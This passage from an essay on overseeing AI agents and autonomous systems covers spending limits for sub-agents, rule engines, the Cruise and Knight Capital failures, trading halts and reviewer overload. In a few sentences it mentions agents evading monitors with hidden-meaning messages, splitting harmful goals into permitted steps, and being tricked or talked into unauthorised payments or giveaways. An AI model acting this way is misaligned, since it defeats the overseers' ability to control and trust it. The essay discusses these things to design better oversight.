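To prevent this, every grant must come out of the giver's own limit. If *B* is an agent's limit, *S* is what it has spent itself and *G* is the sum of the allowances it has granted, then *S* + *G* must never exceed *B*. After two grants of €4,000, the purchasing agent has €2,000 left, so its third sub-agent can receive at most €2,000. The same rule applies to sub-agents that start their own helpers. Because each agent's spending and grants fit within its allowance, total spending stays within the original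 €10,000, however many levels of agents there are.

This is safe but somewhat wasteful. If the furniture costs only €1,000, the other €3,000 goes unused while the computer buyer may run short. The purchasing agent can reclaim the money, but it must first cancel that part of the furniture buyer's allowance, or both could spend it.

A shared balance is more flexible. Each sub-agent may spend up to €4,000, but every order must also fit within what remains of the €10,000. This limit can fail when two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment. If €7,000 has been spent, both could see €3,000 left and each order €2,500 of goods, which again brings the total to €12,000. The payment service therefore has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, so that the slower agent sees only €500. It also has to count orders when agents place them, since invoices may arrive weeks later.

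In either arrangement, the payment service should enforce the rule, because an agent that divided its budget wrongly may also get the subtraction wrong. Reed and colleagues point out that a user sets an agent's goal while the agent chooses the means, including which other agents to recruit. The company may not know in advance how many sub-agents there will be, so it cannot rely on giving each one a suitable instruction.

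### Three designs for enforcing limits

Researchers have proposed several ways to build limits into systems of agents. Three of these differ mainly in how much they leave to the agent.

*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) leaves the agent the most freedom. It separates rules into three layers. Organisations have norms for what their members must, may and must not do. Agents have preferences, which guide their own choices. Things and services, such as a freezer or a database, have policies on who may use them and how. The separation makes sense because different parties control different things. A clinic that can program the lock on its freezer has no such control over a patient's agent, which may decline to adopt the clinic's norms.

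They illustrate this with a vaccination centre during a shortage. A policy restricts the robotic arm that fetches doses from cold storage, while norms set the order of priority and forbid staff to favour their relatives. A patient's agent can argue for an exception if it believes the patient is eligible. A physician's agent may decide to break the rule about relatives if a dose would otherwise expire, and prepare a defence of its decision.

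Such discretion is useful when the people who wrote the norms could not foresee every case, but dangerous when a limit must always hold. If the €10,000 budget is only a norm, the agents can spend €12,000 and explain why afterwards, whereas a policy in the payment service would block the order that exceeded the budget. Kampik and colleagues likewise distinguish checking compliance after the event from enforcement that prevents violations. Their framework is conceptual, and the vaccination scenario shows that it can describe a complicated case, but not how often real agents would follow the norms.

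AgenticRei, a system by Joshi and colleagues, uses a separate rule engine, rather than the agent, to decide which actions are allowed. The system intercepts each attempt to use a tool or message another agent and reduces it to the actor, the action and the target, which the engine checks against its rules. The system also blocks the action if no rule applies or the engine fails. So if someone tricks the language model into attempting a forbidden payment, the payment still does not go through.

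AgenticRei can also attach duties to a permission. In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the head of information security by a deadline. The system records the deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. Other rules waive a duty in particular circumstances or determine which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. For example, approval from a named compliance authority can override a general ban on exporting regulated data.

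A prototype of the system was demonstrated with five example policies. On a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every action. But the prototype only simulates credential verification by matching the issuer's name, without checking a cryptographic signature, so a real deployment would need stronger protection against forged approvals. The system can track whether an agent has carried out a duty, but it cannot make the agent do so. The work also leaves unsolved how a subordinate authority could add rules without overriding those of its parent.

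One of the five policies stops a payments agent from making high-value payments without treasury approval, but it classifies each payment separately. Three payments of €4,000 could therefore all count as ordinary, even if together they exceed the budget. AgenticRei's engine holds stable rules rather than a running record of each agent's actions, so another component would have to supply the total.

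*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a heavier procedure for a small number of consequential actions. The agent can plan freely but cannot carry out these actions on its own. It declares the action it intends to take, and a central hub gives it a random identifier and a list of required proofs. The agent collects the proofs from independent sources, each of which checks one fact and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks that the signatures are valid and that the proofs are complete, current and meant for this request, then applies a fixed rule. If the request passes, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow authorisation to do so.

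To release new software, for example, the agent needs proof that the code passed its tests, that the tests cover at least 80% of it, that two reviewers approved it and left no unresolved comments, and that a security scan found no serious vulnerabilities. The agent cannot forge these proofs because it does not have the sources' signing keys. A second example covers prescribing, where the proofs include a check for drug interactions and a valid licence. Salfeld-Nebgen also provides a proof-of-concept program. The examples and the program show that the mechanism is feasible, but finding out whether it prevents mistakes would require a trial in a working hospital or software company.

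A signature proves who vouched for a fact, but the fact may still be false, or it may change between the check and the action. A short expiry time reduces the risk of a change but doesn't eliminate it. Collecting the proofs takes too long for routine work. Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that an agent could split a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps.

The three sub-agents do this by accident. Each can prove that its purchase is within its €4,000 limit. The hub could also require proof of the remaining total, but two agents could each obtain valid proof of the same €3,000 balance, so the source has to reserve the money when it signs.

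A company could combine these designs by checking every tool call at run time, requiring signed proofs for irreversible actions, and relying on norms for agents it doesn't own. But all three enforce whatever limit their users write down, so none helps if nobody has noticed that the limit should apply to the total.

### Who may set the limits

In California, two state bodies, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission, hold most of the power over robotaxis. When the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the Mexican border in November 2025, the company still needed the commission's approval to serve San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

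NHTSA, the federal regulator, investigates vehicles nationwide. It opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the vehicle launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The DMV has authority only in California. After the November order, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, which the DMV could not have required.

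Cities have much less power. After a Waymo killed a popular neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in 2025, a city supervisor could not simply restrict the cars. She instead called for a resolution to give residents more say, as KTVU's *Waymo in Wine Country?* reports.

New state rules in 2026 changed this a little. Police in San Bruno had stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, according to Geo News' *California will 'ticket' self-driving cars* (2026). Local emergency officials can now also order fleets out of an area. The same rules authorise the DMV to impose targeted restrictions on a company, and they also allow driverless heavy trucks, which the Teamsters union is challenging in court, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California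 DMV over driverless truck rules*.

Another law, SB 1246, will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when robotaxis obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). It does not take effect until 2028, and a car that holds up a fire engine for 20 minutes would stay below the threshold. As of November 2026, local officials can report violations and clear an emergency scene, but the state decides where robotaxis may normally operate.

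This arrangement makes sense partly because a single trip can cross several city boundaries, and a different set of rules in each city would be hard to follow. Cities also disagree with one another. San Jose's mayor urged regulators to allow the service while San Francisco officials were complaining about blocked emergency vehicles. But blocked streets affect San Francisco directly, and its officials know better than the state which streets its fire engines need.

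*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that governing requires both ability and legitimacy. Ability is the practical power to inspect, enforce and adapt, and legitimacy is the basis on which an authority can justify its power. In California, ability and legitimacy are spread across different parties. San Francisco has a strong claim to a say in what happens on its streets but little legal power. Waymo can change how its whole fleet behaves, but the public did not choose it to set the rules of the road. The DMV has legal authority but must judge Waymo's corrections largely from evidence Waymo provides.

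Giving cities full control would not solve that last problem, since most probably have even fewer engineers to examine the evidence. It seems better to leave vehicle safety to the state and give cities more power over matters such as where the cars may stop or wait.

### What the law asks of AI agents

A robotaxi company needs permits before it can carry passengers, but a company generally doesn't need a permit to use an AI agent in its purchasing department. The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to regulate AI in general, but lawmakers drafted it before agents were in wide use (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

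Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those intended for education or the justice system. An agent made only for buying office chairs would probably not be high-risk, but a general-purpose agent that can also sort job applications may be. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a provider can avoid the high-risk label only by genuinely excluding such uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's own materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

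Once these duties apply, the provider of a high-risk agent must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The organisation using the agent must assign competent people to oversight, monitor the agent and suspend it if certain risks arise. However, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not clearly require the organisation to use the provider's oversight measures. If a provider supplies an approval step for large purchases, for example, the organisation might be able to leave it switched off.

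American bank regulators left a different gap. Joshi and colleagues note that the regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, although banks remain responsible for governing these systems. British financial regulation holds people responsible on the assumption that they can foresee and control the risks of their work. Reed and colleagues argue that this assumption weakens when a bank uses an agent, because the companies that built and adapted the agent hold much of the knowledge about its faults. They want regulation to cover those companies as well.

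The AI Act's article on human oversight specifies the required result and lets the provider choose the method. It has no rule on how an agent may divide a budget among sub-agents, so a company that wants its €10,000 limit to still apply when an agent delegates spending has to build such a rule into its own payment system.

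## Observing and understanding the systems

A limit is only useful if somebody can tell whether the system is staying within it. This takes two capabilities that people often confuse. Observing means receiving information about what the system is doing. Understanding means being able to interpret that information using a process model, which is a picture of the system's current state and how it will respond. Either can fail while the other works, and it matters which one has failed, because an overseer who misreads good data gains little from getting more of it.

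### Mopping with hot water

Slips and falls are the leading cause of injury in fast food restaurants, and dirty floors are more slippery. *Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) discusses research on 36 restaurants, 25 of which used a floor cleaner containing enzymes. Hot water deactivates the enzymes, so the cleaner works only with cold water. Yet 62% of the employees using it said they mopped with warm or hot water.

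These employees had all the information they needed about the water and the floor, but their process model, that hotter water cleans better, was wrong for this product, though correct for ordinary detergents. Managers typically received guidance about the cold water, but few were there to see the mopping, which staff usually did during the night shift.

A thermometer in the bucket would not have helped the staff, and another training course would not have helped the managers. The researchers recommended, among other things, a dispenser that supplies only cold water, which prevents the mistake even if nobody is watching and nobody knows about enzymes. Problems with autonomous systems rarely have such a simple fix.

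### The Cruise collision

Cruise was a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing against the light in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) commissioned the fullest account, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent, and filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission.

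The car had correctly tracked both the woman and the Nissan until the Nissan hit her. Its software checked whether either of them was likely to cross its path, but not whether they might hit each other. This omission may not have changed the outcome of the car's first impact with her. To avoid her completely, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was about when she landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

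The dragging resulted from a failure of understanding. The software had lost the woman's true position and classified the impact as a side collision. Its programmed response to a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not detect this because of a labelling error in its map, so the car set off again and reached 7.7 miles per hour.

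Throughout this time, a camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because the software detected that one rear wheel was not turning in step with the others and treated this as a fault that required an immediate stop. Otherwise the car might have driven on for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to pull over. Cruise said its own engineers had reached the same conclusions about the causes.

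Information then travelled through the company at very uneven speeds. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the dragging. A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths behind the car and took photographs, which were in the company's database by 2:23 a.m. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had uploaded all the car's other data. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had examined data at the remote assistance centre posted in a channel with 77 employees that the car had probably moved with the woman beneath it. The internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team had seen, according to Fortune (2024).

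Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, before the company's meetings with the DMV, NHTSA and city officials. The staff giving the briefings planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", so they did not point out the dragging in their initial meetings with the regulators. Connection problems in three of the meetings probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Even with a perfect connection, officials could have watched the video without understanding what had happened, because nobody had mentioned the dragging and the 45-second video showed nine camera views at once.

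The DMV says that Cruise did not disclose the dragging and that the DMV learned of it from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, three weeks after the collision. Quinn Emanuel could not determine which video the DMV had seen, and found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it was working for Cruise and did not interview the regulators. Its timeline of what employees knew is therefore probably more reliable than its account of what happened in the meetings.

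NHTSA found that two of Cruise's written reports omitted the dragging, which is harder to blame on a bad connection. The agency discovered the dragging by watching a video it had requested from the company. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. It had already recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

### Logs and identifiers

Cruise's regulators depended heavily on data from the company they were overseeing. This dependence is typical of oversight that uses logs, because the system's operator or its supplier produces them almost instantly, while outsiders usually receive them later, if at all.

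Even paying customers may see only part of an AI agent's log. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Ten gave detailed traces of their actions and showed their reasoning, while another six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. For many agents sold to businesses, the documentation did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

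When one company builds on another's product, each has only some of the information needed to understand the resulting system. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers set up agents for their own workflows. It cannot foresee all the ways customers will use these agents, and the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. An investigator may therefore need records from HubSpot, the customer, and the company that made the model.

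Regulators could demand wider access to logs, but logs of an agent's work contain its users' letters, purchases and medical questions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists providing access to user logs without unacceptable harm to privacy among the unsolved technical problems. A complete log may also be hard to interpret. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could coordinate through messages with a hidden meaning, which a monitor would record in full but mistake for ordinary text.

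A shop's server records every visit to its website immediately, but the shop may not be able to tell whether the visitor is a person or an agent. An agent identifier solves this if the agent's developer supplies one. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable identification strings and network addresses for websites to check. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and home or local network addresses, which made their traffic look human. Only ChatGPT Agent signed each request cryptographically, so that a website could verify where it came from. Twenty-one of the agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

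Some developers and websites disagree about whether an agent should be treated like a human user or like a crawler. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant and need not obey the instructions that websites publish for crawlers. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself. Perplexity's comparison is reasonable for a single page, but a human assistant cannot visit thousands of pages in an hour, and a website may need to treat the two differently for that reason alone. A signed identifier can prove that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it does not show who gave the agent its task or what the task was.

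### Incident reports and the rules behind them

The company involved in an incident usually writes the report on it. The main federal rule for driverless cars, NHTSA's Standing General Order, requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. As of late 2024, companies had to report specified crashes within one calendar day of receiving notice, according to *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024).

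A deadline this short gives the regulator a chance to act before the next crash, but the company may not yet understand what happened. The regulator therefore also needs later reports and a way to check them. The requirement to cover events after the crash mattered in Cruise's case, because a report that ended at the first impact would have described only a collision that was probably unavoidable.

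Crash reports, like injury counts, leave out disruptions such as a blocked bus. Similarly, Flach and colleagues note that restaurant supervisors probably learn only of slips that injure someone or disrupt work. The researchers asked employees to report slips every week, so they could also count those that did no harm. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they may reveal a dangerous floor or a software fault before anybody gets hurt.

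A count of crashes also means little without the distance driven. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report its mileage, the number of cars in operation and whether they had drivers. Cruise also had to report traffic citations, observed violations of traffic law and software updates likely to affect its cars' driving. These extra duties applied to Cruise, not the whole industry, for a base term of two years.

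The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the organisations using them will have to keep the logs. Lawmakers have postponed these duties, so neither yet applies to an agent working in a high-risk field.

### Registers and inspections

Public registers let outsiders compare companies. The AI Agent Index is an unofficial one, compiled by researchers from what developers publish. It covers 30 agents, with eight fields for each on safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The share missing was 66% for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields,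 while the products of Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one.

These figures measure disclosure rather than safety, because a developer may have tested an agent thoroughly without publishing anything, and the researchers did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The entries also describe the agents as of 31 December 2025, and developers can change their software at any time.

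Official oversight can go out of date for the same reason. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They also argue that intermittent monitoring does not equip regulators to oversee agents that adapt as they work.

Inspections let the overseer decide what to look at. NHTSA's request for the Cruise video was a small inspection, and it exposed an omission that the written reports could not have revealed. But inspectors see only part of what happens and depend on employees to tell them about the rest.

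At the Millstone nuclear power station in the United States, the regulator had that information well before it responded strongly enough. According to Flach and colleagues, cost pressure from the 1980s onwards led to maintenance backlogs and growing complaints from workers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was receiving about 50 allegations a year from employees, but it became more active only at the start of 1996, when *Time* magazine was preparing a story about alleged harassment of employees who raised safety concerns. It then put the plant on a watch list and required the owner to demonstrate compliance before restarting any of the three reactors, which had shut down for refuelling and equipment problems. Later it had the owner hire an independent team to oversee the reforms.

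### What a record has to contain

Janssen (2026) explains in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that records can support oversight only if someone makes the legally relevant fact measurable, records it, connects the record to a decision rule, and ties the rule to an intervention. At Millstone the allegations existed, but complaints do not trigger action unless the regulator has decided what number or kind of complaint requires it.

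Most of Janssen's argument is about whether the log records the relevant fact. He imagines a company with two AI agents. One can read confidential files about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The rules forbid confidential information from reaching the traders. The log shows that the first agent read a file and the second later sent a message, and it marks both actions as permitted. It doesn't show whether the message contained information from the file, so nobody can tell from the log whether the company broke the rule.

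The record would have to add legal categories for the events, marking the file as confidential and the trading desk as a place where such information must not go. It would also have to add the relation between the events, which is that the message drew on the file. An investigator needs the relation to know that confidential information reached the traders, and the categories to know that this was forbidden. Protecting the log against tampering does not help, because the log never contained this information.

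A log may show that an agent made a payment at 2:05 p.m. without showing whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it. A company could therefore meet a duty to keep logs and still have no evidence that effective human oversight was possible.

Even an adequate record is not enough without the other capabilities. If the company learns on Friday that confidential information reached the traders on Monday, it can investigate, but the traders may already have used the information. To prevent that, the company needs a rule that messages drawing on a confidential file must be held back, and software that applies the rule before delivery.

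One objection is that this is nearly true by definition, since nobody can use a record to answer a question about something it leaves out. Janssen accepts that his criterion would be trivial if the records companies already keep contained these categories and relations. He has designed an experiment in which one panel of experts gets plain logs, a second gets logs showing where information came from, and a third gets records with the legal categories as well. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. As of July 2026, he had not reported any results.

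Investigators can also combine several incomplete records. The Cruise engineer inferred the dragging from remote assistance data before he could watch the full video. But this took a skilled person several hours for one serious collision, and a company whose agents send thousands of messages a day cannot investigate each one this way. Janssen's proposal is therefore most useful for frequent, routine events. Even a well-designed record can be incomplete or false, though, and the proposal covers only yes-or-no questions about particular events, so it would not show whether an agent that screens job applicants treats them fairly overall.

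### Testing agents alone and together

Overseers need to predict what a system will do as well as know what it has done. Much of the knowledge needed for prediction comes from testing, either with real tools and users or in a simulation. Tests of an agent should cover the whole product, because its safety depends on its planning, tools and memory as well as on the underlying model. Yet only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had safety documentation specific to the agent.

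Even a thorough test of one agent can miss behaviour that arises between agents. Suppose two online shops sell the same lamp and each lets an agent set the price. The first agent charges 1% less than the competitor, and the second charges 25% more because its shop delivers faster. A tester who checks each agent against a fixed competing price of €100 sees prices of €99 and €125, which are both reasonable.

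When the agents respond to each other, every round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375. After ten rounds, a €100 price becomes about €840. Each agent follows its rule correctly. Prices rise because the product of the two factors is greater than 1, and testing each agent separately doesn't measure that product. A cap on each agent's price would stop the rise, but the agent's designer would first have to realise that the competitor might also be an agent.

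Evaluators can test agents in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. Thirty agents can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and testers may also need to vary the agents' instructions and the order in which they act. An organisation that owns all its agents can test the combinations it plans to use, but on the open internet it may not know which agents its own will meet. Both Reid and colleagues and Reuel and colleagues list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the field's unsolved problems. Nearly all the agents in the index use models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, which helps a little because evaluators can study a few models closely.

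Test results for a group of agents can transfer badly to a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. In the first trial, in 2025, the agent lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving employees steep discounts when they asked. Anthropic later repeated the trial with newer models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

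The system had passed a test with its agents working together in one office, then failed in another office with different people. There was only one trial in each office, and users could easily manipulate the agents, so the losses do not show that interaction between the two agents caused the trouble. An experiment to test this would run the same agents separately and then together, with the same customers and stock, and compare the results over many trials.

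Simulations let developers repeat trials cheaply and test situations that would be too dangerous on a real street. But a simulation contains only the kinds of interaction its designers included. Cruise's driving software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide. A simulator in which other road users never hit one another would not have produced such a collision, however many miles the car drove in it.

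## Intervening in time

Before dawn the day after the collision, a Cruise engineer worked out that the company's car had probably moved with a woman beneath it. That was quick for an investigation, but hours too late to help her. Besides observing and understanding a system, overseers have to act before it does serious harm, and with autonomous systems they often have very little time.

### The timing condition

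An intervention can prevent serious harm only if *D* + *C* + *A* < *H*. Here *D* is the time from the start of the problem until it is detected, *C* is the time to choose a response, *A* is the time to carry it out, and *H* is the time from the start of the problem to serious harm.

Each stage has its own delays. Detecting a problem includes waiting for the next measurement, transmitting it and getting somebody to read it. Choosing a response includes working out what is wrong and, in many organisations, finding someone with the authority to act. Acting includes getting the order to the machine and waiting for it to take effect. For example, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour needs over two seconds to stop with the brakes fully on.

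In Tempe, Uber's car had to start braking hard no later than about 1.3 seconds before the impact. It detected Elaine Herzberg early enough to have roughly four seconds to choose what to do, but its software spent that time reclassifying her.

Suppose a company's AI agent starts issuing unjustified refunds of €50 each, ten a minute. A monitoring program checks the totals every 5 minutes, an employee opens the alert 10 minutes later, her manager takes 15 minutes to approve a shutdown, and the shutdown takes 1 minute. In the worst case, the agent runs for 31 minutes and pays out €15,500. Making the shutdown instant would save only €500, while letting the employee stop the agent without approval would save €7,500. A payment service that caps refunds at €1,000 an hour would end the loss after two minutes without anyone stepping in, although it might also block genuine refunds on a busy day.

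*H* is usually the hardest of the four to estimate because it depends on the surroundings, as with a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The most detailed account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

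The software was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them out for trading. Knight had updated it for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

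The router ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In response to 212 customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

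Knight could have caught the mistake before it did any harm. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to act. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account used partly to hold trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. The monitoring tool did not display limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. These trades averaged almost $2.5 million a second. At that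 pace, the account would have passed its limit in under a second, too quickly for a person watching a screen to enforce it.

Technicians then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because those servers started running Power Peg as well.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Yet one of the firm's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a limit on profit and loss. Nobody would have needed to know about Power Peg to halt the router. The SEC mentions a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This comparison would have shown millions of orders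 going out against 212 coming in, which would have been enough reason to stop the router.

Stopping would have inconvenienced customers, because the router handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares. But the loss averaged more than $10 million a minute, so a strong suspicion was enough to justify stopping.

### The five-second halt of 6 May 2010

An automatic halt had worked much better two years earlier, during the Flash Crash. On 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then largely recovered. One of the main markets involved was the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's trade in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software calculated that further trades could set off a cascade of falling prices, and it paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed,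 prices steadied and then began to rise.

The five-second halt interrupted a process in which sales lowered the price and lower prices triggered more sales, and it gave buyers a chance to come back, even though five seconds is too short for anyone to diagnose a market crash. The exchange had decided in advance what would trigger a halt, so *C* was close to zero. At Knight, people tried to make the same decision during the emergency and took 45 minutes.

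It is hard to say how much of the recovery the halt caused, because nobody can rerun that afternoon without it. The halt also covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. A few traded for as little as a penny before exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

Regulators responded by extending automatic halts to individual shares. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, at first only for companies in the S&P 500. In 2013 they began to replace these pauses with a system called limit up-limit down. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Revised rules for the whole market pause trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day and again at 13%, and end trading for the day at 20%.

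In November 2010 the SEC also adopted the market access rule, which it had proposed before the crash. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. It applied to Knight from July 2011, over a year before the losses. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

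Price-based trading halts are not a substitute for a firm's own limits, because a broker can lose a lot of money in shares whose prices never move far enough to trigger a halt. The SEC identified 75 stocks in which Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to a price move of over 5%, but it listed only 37 of them as having moved by more than 10%.

### Oversight saturation

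Automatic halts suit problems that a program can recognise from a number, such as a price or a count of orders. Many other decisions still go to people, and these can arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, even when each reviewer works quickly. Reid and colleagues list this condition, called oversight saturation, among the ways systems of AI agents can escape human control.

Suppose 20 reviewers each clear 30 requests an hour, so the team handles 600 an hour. If 1,500 requests arrive in an hour, 900 are still waiting at the end of it, and a new request that joins the back of the queue will wait 90 minutes.

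The delay can matter much sooner than that. Each review takes two minutes, so a request that needs an answer within five minutes can wait in the queue for at most three. The team clears 30 requests in three minutes, and the backlog, growing by 15 a minute, reaches 30 after two minutes. Almost every request that arrives after that gets its answer too late while the surge lasts.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fall to 450 an hour after the first hour, the team reduces the backlog by only 150 an hour and needs six hours to clear it.

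Reviewers can avoid a visible queue by rushing. To keep up with 1,500 requests an hour, each would have to review a request in 48 seconds instead of two minutes, and some would probably start approving requests without reading them properly. A company that measures only waiting times would not notice the problem.

Fifty reviewers could handle the surge, but most of them would have little to do on a normal day. It is often cheaper to let one decision settle several requests. If each decision settled three on average, the original 20 reviewers could clear 1,800 an hour. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, turn this into a design condition based on Ashby's law. The variety the human team can handle, multiplied by the gain from its tools, must at least equal the peak variety in the agents' behaviour. Variety is hard to measure, so in practice a company might have to count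 requests instead. But the condition is right to use the peak, because a team with spare time on average can still fail in its busiest hour. They also point out that a company that gets better at deploying agents automatically will outgrow its human oversight sooner.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages.

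The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times and for different reasons, so a modest team can support a large fleet. The blackout made many of them request help at once for the same reason. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, including some caused by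 ordinary traffic.

The city's emergency services considered the stops more serious, according to the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Firefighters heading for the substation had to move a Waymo out of the way at about 2:20 p.m., hours before the company suspended its service. Stationary Waymos also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes.

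Waiting at a junction reduced each car's own risk of a collision, but for the ambulance the waiting car was the hazard.

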